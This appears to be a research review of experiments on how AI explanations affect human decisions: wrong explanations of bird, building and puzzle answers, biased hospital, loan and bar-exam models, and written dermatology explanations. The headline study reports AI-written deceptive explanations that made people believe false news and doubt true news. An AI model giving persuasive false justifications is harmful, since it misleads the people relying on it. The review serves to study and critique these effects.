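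Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this greater confidence without greater accuracy as a sign of automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine too readily. It is a reason for concern, but the study did not report whether people accepted more of the model's wrong answers. The result also does not prove that the explanations were useless. For the version with the best accuracy estimate, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times those without an explanation, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.8 to 1.7.

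None of the calculated measures was associated with higher ratings of clarity or confidence. People were least likely to call the explanation clear when it came from the version that did best when the researchers removed its top features. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although many designers expect short explanations to be easier to use. The display may have hidden part of this difference, since it always showed only the four largest attributions.

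This is good evidence that faithfulness scores don't predict how clear an explanation seems, which is a matter of plausibility, but much weaker evidence about whether they predict how much it helps people. The researchers did not test whether the scores predicted accuracy, and accuracy differed too little between the eight versions for such a test to show much. If people's confidence is unjustified, a measure that fails to predict it may even be working as it should.

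The signal charts are the more direct test because they link correctness to what people could do. They suggest that a low score is a useful warning, since people learned almost nothing from maps that were 30% off target. A high score isn't enough to show that an explanation will help, because more than half the people given perfect maps still couldn't predict the AI well. A developer can't use these results to set a target score, though, because Baer and colleagues measured overlap with a region they had created themselves, while the usual tests remove features from a real model. It is unknown whether 85% on one of those tests corresponds to 85% overlap on a signal chart.

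## Birds, buildings and news headlines: explanations that are wrong

In the signal-chart experiment, Baer and colleagues varied how far a heat map was off target, but the AI's answer was always right. In practice the answer can be wrong too, and either the answer or the explanation can be wrong without the other. A language model can name the right diagnosis but give a false reason for it, which may lead people to reject good advice (underreliance). It can also argue well for a wrong diagnosis, which may lead people to accept bad advice (overreliance).

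### Birds: all four combinations

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, tested every combination with 136 people who identified birds from photographs. Participants first named the species on their own, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and could change their answer. The explanation was either a short description of the bird's features or the three photographs the AI rated most similar, shown without species names. Each person judged twelve birds, three for each combination, and got no feedback.

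The researchers called an explanation correct if it fitted the AI's answer, whether or not that answer was true:

| AI's answer | Explanation | Example with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Fits the answer | The right species, with three photographs of that species |
| Right | Does not fit | A Nashville warbler, correctly named, with a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart |
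| Wrong | Fits the answer | The wrong species, with three photographs of that wrong species |
| Wrong | Does not fit | A Tennessee warbler, named as an orange-crowned warbler, with three Tennessee warblers |

In the last example, the photographs match the bird but not the AI's answer, so an attentive person could use this "incorrect" explanation to identify the bird correctly.

A short test divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. The non-experts could name hardly any of the twelve birds alone, so they depended heavily on the AI:

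| Non-experts' accuracy | Descriptions | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6% | 8% |
| With AI, explanation fits its answer | 49% | 49% |
| With AI, explanation does not fit | 43% | 37% |

The AI was right about half of the birds, so anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 50%. Non-experts copied nearly all of them when the explanations fitted. When the photographs didn't fit, they often rejected correct answers. The wrong descriptions were less harmful, perhaps because a wrong head colour in a sentence is harder to spot than three pictures of different birds.

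Experts had trouble with a different combination, a wrong answer from the AI with photographs that matched it. Experts who had first named the right species kept their answer 57% of the time when the photographs didn't fit the AI's wrong answer, but only 29% of the time when all three showed the species the AI had named (p < 0.001). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the experts took the agreement among the photographs as confirmation. The descriptions had no such effect. The finding probably rests on little more than a hundred decisions, because only 42 experts saw photographs and each saw six wrong answers, some of them about birds they had already misidentified.

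So an explanation that fitted the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and, at least for experts with photographs, hurt their accuracy when it was wrong. Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these effects partly cancelled out. This may be why the main analysis found that the explanations' correctness did not significantly affect final accuracy, even though people adopted right answers significantly more often when the explanation fitted.

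The researchers also asked participants whether they prefer to think in words or in pictures. People who prefer words lost the most accuracy, 12.5 percentage points, when a description didn't fit the answer. But the researchers found no statistically significant link between these preferences and sensitivity to wrong explanations, so the figure may be a chance result in a small group. No group saw only the AI's answers, so the study can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

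### Buildings: right answers with wrong reasons

An experiment on architecture included that missing group. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people in the United States to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants first judged six pictures alone, then twelve with or without AI help, then six more alone. The AI's answers were always right. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations of at most three sentences each. The wrong explanations pointed to things visible in the picture but described the features of another style.

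There were 40 people in each group. Afterwards, all of them described the three styles in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. Two human raters agreed well with its scores. The first column below is calculated from the improvements that the researchers report:

| What people saw in the middle stage | Accuracy before | Middle stage | Alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
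|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer alone | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Since the AI's answers were always correct, people with AI help made errors only when they rejected its advice. People who saw wrong explanations did so 14% of the time, compared with 7.5% for people who saw correct ones (p = 0.021). People who saw wrong explanations did not do significantly worse than people who saw only the answer.

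Spitzer and colleagues also report a "misinformation effect", a term from memory research. Elizabeth Loftus and others found that false information received after an event can distort what people remember of it. Spitzer and colleagues argue that people similarly absorb false ideas from wrong AI explanations and perform worse once the AI is gone. A student might answer every practice question correctly with an AI tutor's help, but learn false ideas from its explanations and do badly on the exam.

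The results support this less strongly than the paper's abstract suggests. In the final test, people who had read wrong explanations scored 9.2 points below those who had read correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Most of that gap existed before either group saw an explanation, when it was 6.7 points. Over the experiment, the group given wrong explanations improved by 11.2 points and the other group by 13.7, a difference that was negligible by the researchers' own test (p = 0.97).

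When the AI's help ended, accuracy fell by 22.7 points in the group with wrong explanations and by 22.5 points among people who had seen only the answers. The researchers also point out that the fall was largest in the group with wrong explanations, but nearly all of it must come from losing answers that were always right.

The written descriptions are better evidence for the misinformation effect. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles significantly less well than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). This suggests that they absorbed some false ideas, even if the final six-picture test was too short to show a clear effect on their accuracy. But the difference from people who had read correct explanations was again not significant (p = 0.10).

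People given wrong explanations also rated the task as somewhat more demanding, at 33.6 out of 100, compared with 28.3 for people given right ones. All the explanations were short, so their length can't explain the difference. Matching a building to a description of another style may be hard work. People given wrong explanations trusted the AI almost as much as those given right ones (47.1 compared with 48.8), so many of them may not have realised the explanations were wrong.

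### Logic puzzles: when doubt is reasonable

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues found in *Explanations considered harmful* (2024) that people could lose the benefit of a right answer when it came with a wrong explanation, even on puzzles where they might have checked the answer. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in AI, with answers and explanations from a simulated version of ChatGPT. In one puzzle, students had to find the odd one out in a list of words. The AI correctly picked "flowers" but said the other words were colours, when they were the names of flowers.

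The AI was right on 13 puzzles, but six of those answers came with misleading explanations. Students did significantly worse on these six than on the seven with good explanations (p < 0.001), and the effect was larger for weaker students. Their confidence was not significantly lower, which suggests that they hadn't noticed that the explanations were misleading. Cabitza and colleagues use the term "XAI halo effect" (XAI is short for explainable AI) for the way a bad explanation lowers people's opinion of a good answer.

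The comparison has two weaknesses. The good and misleading explanations belonged to different puzzles, so the six puzzles where a right answer came with a misleading explanation may have been harder. Doubting an answer with a misleading explanation was also sensible, because only half of those answers (6 of 12) were right, while every answer with a good explanation was right. A student who noticed this pattern would have had good reason to doubt the misleading explanations, even if that meant rejecting some right answers.

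When people use an AI system daily, they benefit from being suspicious of its bad explanations if those tend to accompany bad answers. Experiments that attach wrong reasons to right answers measure the harm this suspicion does. Researchers also have to include wrong answers to measure its benefit.

### Headlines: wrong answers with persuasive reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, studied explanations that defend a falsehood. About half of the 1,192 US participants rated news headlines and the others rated trivia. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI judged the statement and the participant could change their rating.

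Some participants saw only a label, "true" or "false". Others also saw a short reason that the language model GPT-3 had written. For every participant, about half of the AI's judgements were honest and half were deceptive, meaning that they called a true statement false or a false one true. Here, "deceptive" describes a judgement's content and doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive.

Deceptive judgements with reasons made people's ratings of headlines 14 percentage points less accurate than they had been before the AI's feedback. To find out how much of the harm came from the reasons, the researchers compared them with the bare labels. These are their estimates, in points on the five-point scale:

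| | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines: deceptive label | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Headlines: further effect of a reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| Trivia: deceptive label | +1.19 | −2.57 |
| Trivia: further effect of a reason | +0.01 | −0.28 |

For headlines, the reasons made the deception significantly more effective, both at raising belief in false headlines and at lowering belief in true ones, but the label alone accounted for more than half of the effect. The figures for true statements probably overstate the drop in belief, because they appear to be interaction terms, which give the difference between the effects on true and on false statements. If so, the label lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.0 point (0.71 − 1.72) and the reason lowered it by another 0.4.

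For trivia, the reasons had no significant effect beyond the label. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have little invested in trivia and accept a label without an argument. At least one trivia statement also seems to be wrongly marked. Flight recorders are orange, but the paper's example treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and counts the explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive. The version published in 2025, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, focuses on the 589 people who rated headlines.

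The titles of both versions make the stronger claim that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones do. Deceptive explanations did change ratings more, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But people had more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. The comparison, which the researchers had not planned, doesn't show that the deceptive arguments were better.

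### What protected people from deceptive explanations

An explanation is logically valid if, whenever it is true, the AI must be right about whether the statement is true or false. Suppose an AI says the headline "City bans bicycles" is true because accidents rose last year. That explanation is invalid, since accidents can rise without a ban.

Invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones did (p = 0.02). For true headlines, the difference between valid and invalid explanations was not significant. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognise bad arguments could help, but they didn't test this. Each headline also had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid ones were about different headlines. Some of the headlines with invalid explanations may just have been less believable.

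Personal traits offered little protection:

- People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone stops to question a tempting first answer, were not significantly harder to deceive.
- People who trusted AI more were more influenced by deceptive labels. Adding a reason didn't make this difference significantly larger.
- People who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when the AI gave a reason for it.

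Participants rated their knowledge after they had seen the AI's feedback, so the last result has two possible explanations. Overconfident people may be easier to fool, or being deceived by a confident explanation may have made people feel well informed. Testing their knowledge beforehand would have avoided this problem.

### Medical students: harm without a matching benefit

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. According to a news report by EndoAI (2026), each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group of 37 received no explanations, a second received correct explanations from an AI, and a third received misleading ones. The students were pre-clinical, according to the commentary *Reconciling how clinical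 reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*.

Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with having none. With misleading explanations, the students were also not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so they could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to check again.

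Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm beginners more than correct ones help them. The trial provides good evidence of harm, but it is less clear that the benefit is smaller. With 37 people per group, a moderate benefit could easily fail to reach significance. A direct test would compare the size of the gain with the size of the loss. How much scores can rise or fall also depends on how hard the questions are. If students get 70% right on their own, correct explanations can raise their scores by at most 30 percentage points, while misleading ones can lower them by up to 70.

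A larger experiment found gains and losses of about the same size. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with advice from an AI. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, though the exact figures differ between versions of the paper. If a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the average effect of adding explanations is

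change in accuracy = 4.3·a − 4.6·(1 − a)

This is positive when a is above about 52%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, explanations add 3.4 points on average, but they still make its errors harder to catch. The persuaded loan officers in the first section showed the same pattern.

### Three explanations for the harm

One possible mechanism is that people learn a false rule. Someone who reads that a feature of Georgian houses is typical of Art Deco may apply this to the next building. The poorer descriptions in the architecture experiment support this idea, as does the finding that some participants who saw the signal charts named patterns the AI didn't use. But a false rule can't explain the effect on headlines, because a reason to believe one story about a politician doesn't apply to the next one.

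People may also treat the presence of a reason as evidence. In a 1978 study cited by Danry and colleagues, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found that people were more willing to grant a request when it came with a reason, even a trivial one. Cabitza and colleagues describe a similar result for AI, in which explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as real ones. But Baer and colleagues cite mixed findings on trust. Wrong explanations increased it in some studies, and nonsensical ones reduced it in others.

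The content of an explanation mattered in most of these experiments, which suggests that people don't accept just any reason. Bird experts responded differently depending on whether the photographs agreed with the AI, and readers of false headlines were less persuaded by invalid arguments than by valid ones. In the architecture experiment, people accepted a right answer no more often when it came with a wrong explanation than when it came alone.

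A third possibility is that people notice what the explanation says but don't know enough to see that it is false. This would explain why wrong explanations did the most harm to right answers among people who weren't bird experts and among weaker puzzle solvers. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, also reports that fluent explanations misled lay people who judged skin images but not doctors.

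Knowledge doesn't always protect people, though. The bird experts gave up right answers when three photographs supported the AI's answer. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians who received suggestions with serious errors inserted scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. The suggestions themselves were wrong, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the harm came from any reasons ChatGPT gave.

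### An experiment that could tell them apart

Separating the three mechanisms would take an experiment with the same cases for everyone and both right and wrong AI answers. Researchers would randomly assign people to see the answer alone, the answer with an empty reason ("this is Art Deco because it has the features of Art Deco"), or the answer with a true or false explanation. They would also teach half of the participants the relevant facts beforehand, and finish with a test without AI. For wrong answers, the mechanisms lead to different predictions:

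| Mechanism | Adding an empty reason | Teaching the facts first | Errors in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a false rule | No effect | Less harm from false explanations | Follow the false rule |
| Treating any reason as evidence | More acceptance | Little change | No particular pattern |
| Lacking the knowledge to check | No effect | Less harm from false explanations | No particular pattern |

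Researchers can identify the second mechanism by giving people an empty reason, and can tell the first from the third by the pattern of later errors. Choosing at random who is taught the subject is a better test of the effect of knowledge than comparing experts with beginners, because the two groups may also differ in confidence, interest and experience with AI.

The architecture experiment comes closest to this design, since one group saw only the answer and people were tested afterwards. It did not include empty reasons or wrong AI answers. The paper reports how many buildings people got wrong in the final test but does not analyse which styles they confused. If people who had read that symmetrical windows are a mark of Art Deco then called Georgian houses Art Deco, that would be direct evidence that they had learned a false rule.

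## Biased models: whether explanations reveal a bad reason

Sometimes an explanation accurately shows that a model relied on a bad reason. If a loan officer can see that the model refused an applicant because she is a woman, they can overrule the refusal or stop using the model. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

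### Huskies in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME and tested whether it could expose a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

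Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing which parts of each picture had driven the prediction.

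| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named the snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was easy in several ways. Both errors suggested that the model relied on snow, and nearly half of the students had mentioned snow before seeing any explanation. They also knew from their studies that models can learn such shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. There was also no comparison group, so some students may have spotted the snow just because they looked at the same pictures twice. *Two4Two* (2021) criticises the study for this.

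Another of their tests used laypeople and a less obvious cue. Two programs classified texts as Christian or atheist. The first scored higher on the usual test (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new websites (57.3% against 69.0%), because it had learned from message headers and authors' names. People on Mechanical Turk who saw the words behind the predictions were good at picking the program that would work better in practice, even though it had scored lower on the usual test.

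*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) repeated the husky test with crowd workers and proper comparison groups. Some people studied the classifier's predictions with explanations, some without, and others with maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of what the classifier used. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 242 people passed the screening for the husky test. The uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers than no explanation did. This comparison was not possible in the signal-chart and bird experiments.

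### A biased model in the hospital

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

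They judged two patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the AI was a standard model. For the other three, it had a bias that the researchers had built in on purpose. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* lists three biases, of which each clinician met one:

- The model gave a high likelihood of heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
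- It gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over.
- It gave a high likelihood of COPD whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used. The accuracy figures below come from adding the reported changes to the baseline of 73.0%.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
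|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heat maps reduced that loss by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps might have undone more than half of the harm or slightly added to it, but the interval rules out a full recovery. With the standard model, the heat maps raised accuracy by a similar amount, about 1.5 points. If clinicians had recognised the biased model's maps as bad, the maps should have helped much more with that model than with the standard one.

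The researchers had tried to make the fault obvious. For pneumonia, they trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia prediction. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model.

To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighting was in the wrong place, recognise this as a fault in the model, ignore its answer and make the diagnosis alone. Jabbour emphasises that heat maps are hard to interpret. A highlighted collarbone does not show that the model is responding to age. Even a clinician who worked that out might have accepted age as a reason, since pneumonia is more common in old people. Clinicians who rejected the model's answer had to rely on their own judgement, and their accuracy when working alone was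 about 73%.

The heat maps also gave clinicians no way to check the AI's answer, because a marked bone, unlike a marked spot on a circuit board, doesn't show whether the answer is right. Most of the harm came from diagnosing illnesses that patients did not have.

Accuracy figures alone can't show which step of the process failed. The trial was an online survey, and each clinician saw the biased model's output for only three patients. Clinicians who work with one model for months might learn to recognise its odd heat maps, or might stop looking at them.

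### Biographies of professors and teachers

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the AI's answer. One group saw no explanation, a second saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "students", and a third saw highlighted words that go with gender, such as "she" or "husband". A highlighted "she" is hard to misunderstand, unlike the coloured area the clinicians had to interpret.

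The highlighting came from two real models, each restricted to one of the vocabularies. Because the researchers picked biographies on which the two models agreed, all three groups got the same advice. Eight of the 14 answers were right. The six wrong answers all followed the stereotype, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors.

In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw explanations with gendered words rated the AI as less fair than people who saw job-related words (2.54 against 3.53 on a five-point scale). They also overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often, but they overruled right answers as well as wrong ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.26). It was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words.

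The study's design made this result likely for anyone who only became more suspicious of the AI. Twelve of the AI's answers fitted the stereotype and half of those were right, so people who overruled more of them without knowing which were wrong would, on average, lose as many correct answers as they gained. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the same suspicion would lower accuracy. The finding that neither kind of highlighting made people better at picking out the wrong answers is more informative.

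The explanations did change how the errors were split between women and men. Without explanations, people labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, while highlighting job-related words widened it. Part of the narrowing came from people labelling more of the men professors as teachers, so the smaller gap alone doesn't show that highlighting gender made decisions fairer.

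### Gender behind neutral words

The people who saw job-related words thought better of the model, even though it made exactly the same mistakes. Removing gender from a model's inputs does not remove gender's influence, because other inputs, called proxies, can stand in for it. The gendered vocabulary in the biography study included "dance", "art" and "engineering", which look neutral but are much more common in the biographies of one sex.

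A simple calculation shows how proxies add up. Suppose a model subtracts one point from a person's "professor" score for each of 20 words, and each word appears in 6% of women's biographies and 1% of men's. The average penalty for being a woman is then

20 × 1 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 1 point

This is the same as subtracting one point for the word "she". But an explanation of any one biography would highlight only one or two harmless-looking words, and many biographies would contain none of them. Every explanation would be faithful, yet the reader would have no reason to suspect bias. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite Lakkaraju and Bastani, who used such correlations to construct explanations that conceal a model's use of sensitive information.

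*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of bias directly. Its 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men but only 40% of the women. Some participants saw a model that used gender itself, while others saw one that used the applicant's university and marked down graduates of women's colleges. Some participants also saw bars showing how much each factor contributed to the prediction.

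With the first model, people who saw the bars were more likely to recognise that it was unfair. With the second, the bars did not significantly change how fair people thought it was. In both cases, people who saw the bars approved fewer women, so their decisions became less equal, even when they had noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions.

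The explanations also made people more accurate by the study's own benchmark. The researchers had assigned genders to real loans in a way that gave women a lower repayment rate, so following the bias produced more right answers. Accuracy and inequality rose largely because of the same change in behaviour.

Explanations that pointed to gender led people to resist the bias in the biography study but to follow it here. One difference is that the biography explanations highlighted only gendered words, while the gender bar here appeared beside bars for ordinary factors such as the applicant's occupation and loan size. The other bars may have made the prediction look well founded, but neither study tested this.

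After ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told everyone that the model approved women at less than 80% of the rate for men, a common legal warning sign of discrimination. They also told some people which colleges had mostly women students. For the college model, learning both facts and seeing the explanation bars led people to recognize the unfairness and approve more women. Without the bars, learning both facts changed people's opinions of the model but not their decisions. The bars therefore helped once people had been told about the bias. But the notice also said that decision-makers should follow the 80% rule, so some people may have been following that instruction.

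### Signals nobody suspects

A spurious signal is a feature that appears alongside the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, like the snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people find such a signal when they don't know what to look for. In their example, an engineer receives a model that detects knee arthritis from the hospital's tag on the X-ray.

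They trained models to depend on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and confirmed the dependence by adding the signal to other images and checking that the answer changed. They then had 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rate classifiers of dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 (definitely would not recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. These are the median ratings:

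| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the defective model. These scores show how strongly a model responds to an idea that the user specifies, such as "stripes", so someone has to think of the right idea first.

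Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who have had no warning, but the median ratings are slightly more favorable to the explanations. Without a warning, people gave the defective model a median rating of 4 when they had no explanation and 3 when they had any of the three, a significant difference. With heat maps, they also rated it lower than the sound model. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The medians are also a rough measure, since people who had a warning but no explanation rated the defective model higher than the sound one.

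The researchers' tests of the heat maps help explain the weak results. If none of the images an engineer inspects has the tag, no heat map can highlight it. If an image has the tag, the heat map may highlight it even when the model ignores the tag. For X-rays of children's hands, the maps from sound and defective models scored between 0.51 and 0.68 on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical. An engineer could therefore miss a real fault or raise a false alarm about a good model. None of the heat-map methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

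### Accurate details that hide the bias

Adding more information can make a bias harder to notice. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

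The researchers divided 83 people into three groups, and each person judged eight candidates with the model's help. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about the computer scientists behind the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and profiles of similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but nothing stated that the model used only race and gender.

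People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also overrelied on it more often (89.3% against 75.3%) and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule.

This comes closer to demonstrating information overload than most of the experiments, because people noticed less after the researchers added accurate material. But the researchers changed the kind of information as well as the amount, and a high accuracy figure and professional-looking charts could impress people without overloading them. Correll and colleagues leave open whether the extra details "soothed" or "numbed" people. Adding the same amount of unimpressive material would help distinguish these two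 effects.

Other recent tests suggest that simpler displays can help. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), people used highlighted words to look for bias in a hate-speech detector's predictions. Some highlighting methods helped, and people did better when the colours showed only how much each word mattered, not which way it pushed the prediction. Perhaps the direction distracts someone who only wants to know whether the name of a religious or ethnic group affected the prediction. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that the better people understood charts explaining biased models, the less they trusted those models.

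### Rejecting a model or correcting its answers

An explanation can expose a bad reason only if it shows the reason as something people recognise and know to be irrelevant. Snow and "she" meet this condition, while bone density, "dance" and a blurred background do not. It also helps if people are looking for a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students how the classifier worked, while Jabbour and colleagues asked the clinicians what was wrong with a patient. No experiment here varied only the question people were asked, but the warning in the dog-breed study had a similar purpose, and it helped only when combined with concept scores.

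The students also had an easier decision. They only had to say whether they trusted the classifier as a whole, and one bad reason was enough to settle that. A doctor who spots a bad reason still has to examine the patient, just as Fok and Weld's loan officer still has to assess the application. Explanations of this kind are therefore more useful for deciding whether to use a model than for correcting its answers one by one.

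Even for that first decision, counting outcomes by group is often more direct. Counting approvals by sex exposes the loan model's bias, whether it works through gender or through women's colleges, and counting predicted failures by race and sex would have exposed the bar-exam model's bias. But someone has to suspect the right group first, and nobody would think to count hospital tags without a reason.

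## Skin disease: written explanations for lay people and doctors

The clinicians who worked with a biased model saw heat maps, which are hard to interpret. Written explanations are easier to follow, but that may make them more persuasive when the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats on lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The detailed figures come from the December 2025 preprint, and its main results for lay people match those that Columbia DBMI gives for the published version.

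### Two tasks and four kinds of help

The 623 lay people first learned the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours and a large diameter. Each person then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, a harmless mole. Half of the photographs showed melanomas. The AI was right about exactly 10 of the 12, which is close to its real accuracy.

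The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of various skin diseases and typed their three most likely diagnoses for each. As they typed, the text box suggested matching names from a list of 445 skin diseases. A different AI model helped them, which was right about 79% of the time.

The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of four kinds of help:

- the AI's answer with its confidence
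- the answer with a heat map
- three similar images with the same diagnosis as the AI's answer
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images

An image classifier made each diagnosis and GPT-4V wrote the explanation afterwards, so the explanations did not describe how the classifier had reached its answer. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and told it to explain the reason for the diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis was right. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to say nothing else. They acknowledge that this prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident.

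Participants also saw the AI's answer at different points. About half first judged each image without the AI, then saw its answer and could revise. The others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered their decision with the answer hidden.

### What lay people gained and lost

AI help raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, which is still below the AI's own 83.3%. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

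| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They came out ahead overall because each person saw five times as many right answers as wrong ones:

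written explanation: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7

answer and confidence: (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) / 12 ≈ 4.7

The second result differs from the 4.8 in the table only through rounding.

With only two options, people who become more accurate when the AI is right, or less accurate when it is wrong, are agreeing with it more often. Compared with showing only the AI's answer, adding a written explanation raised agreement by 4.8 points when the AI was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Discrimination, which is agreement with right answers minus agreement with wrong ones, therefore fell by 1.7 points. As in the loan example in the first section, the explanations mainly persuaded people and did not help them tell good advice from bad.

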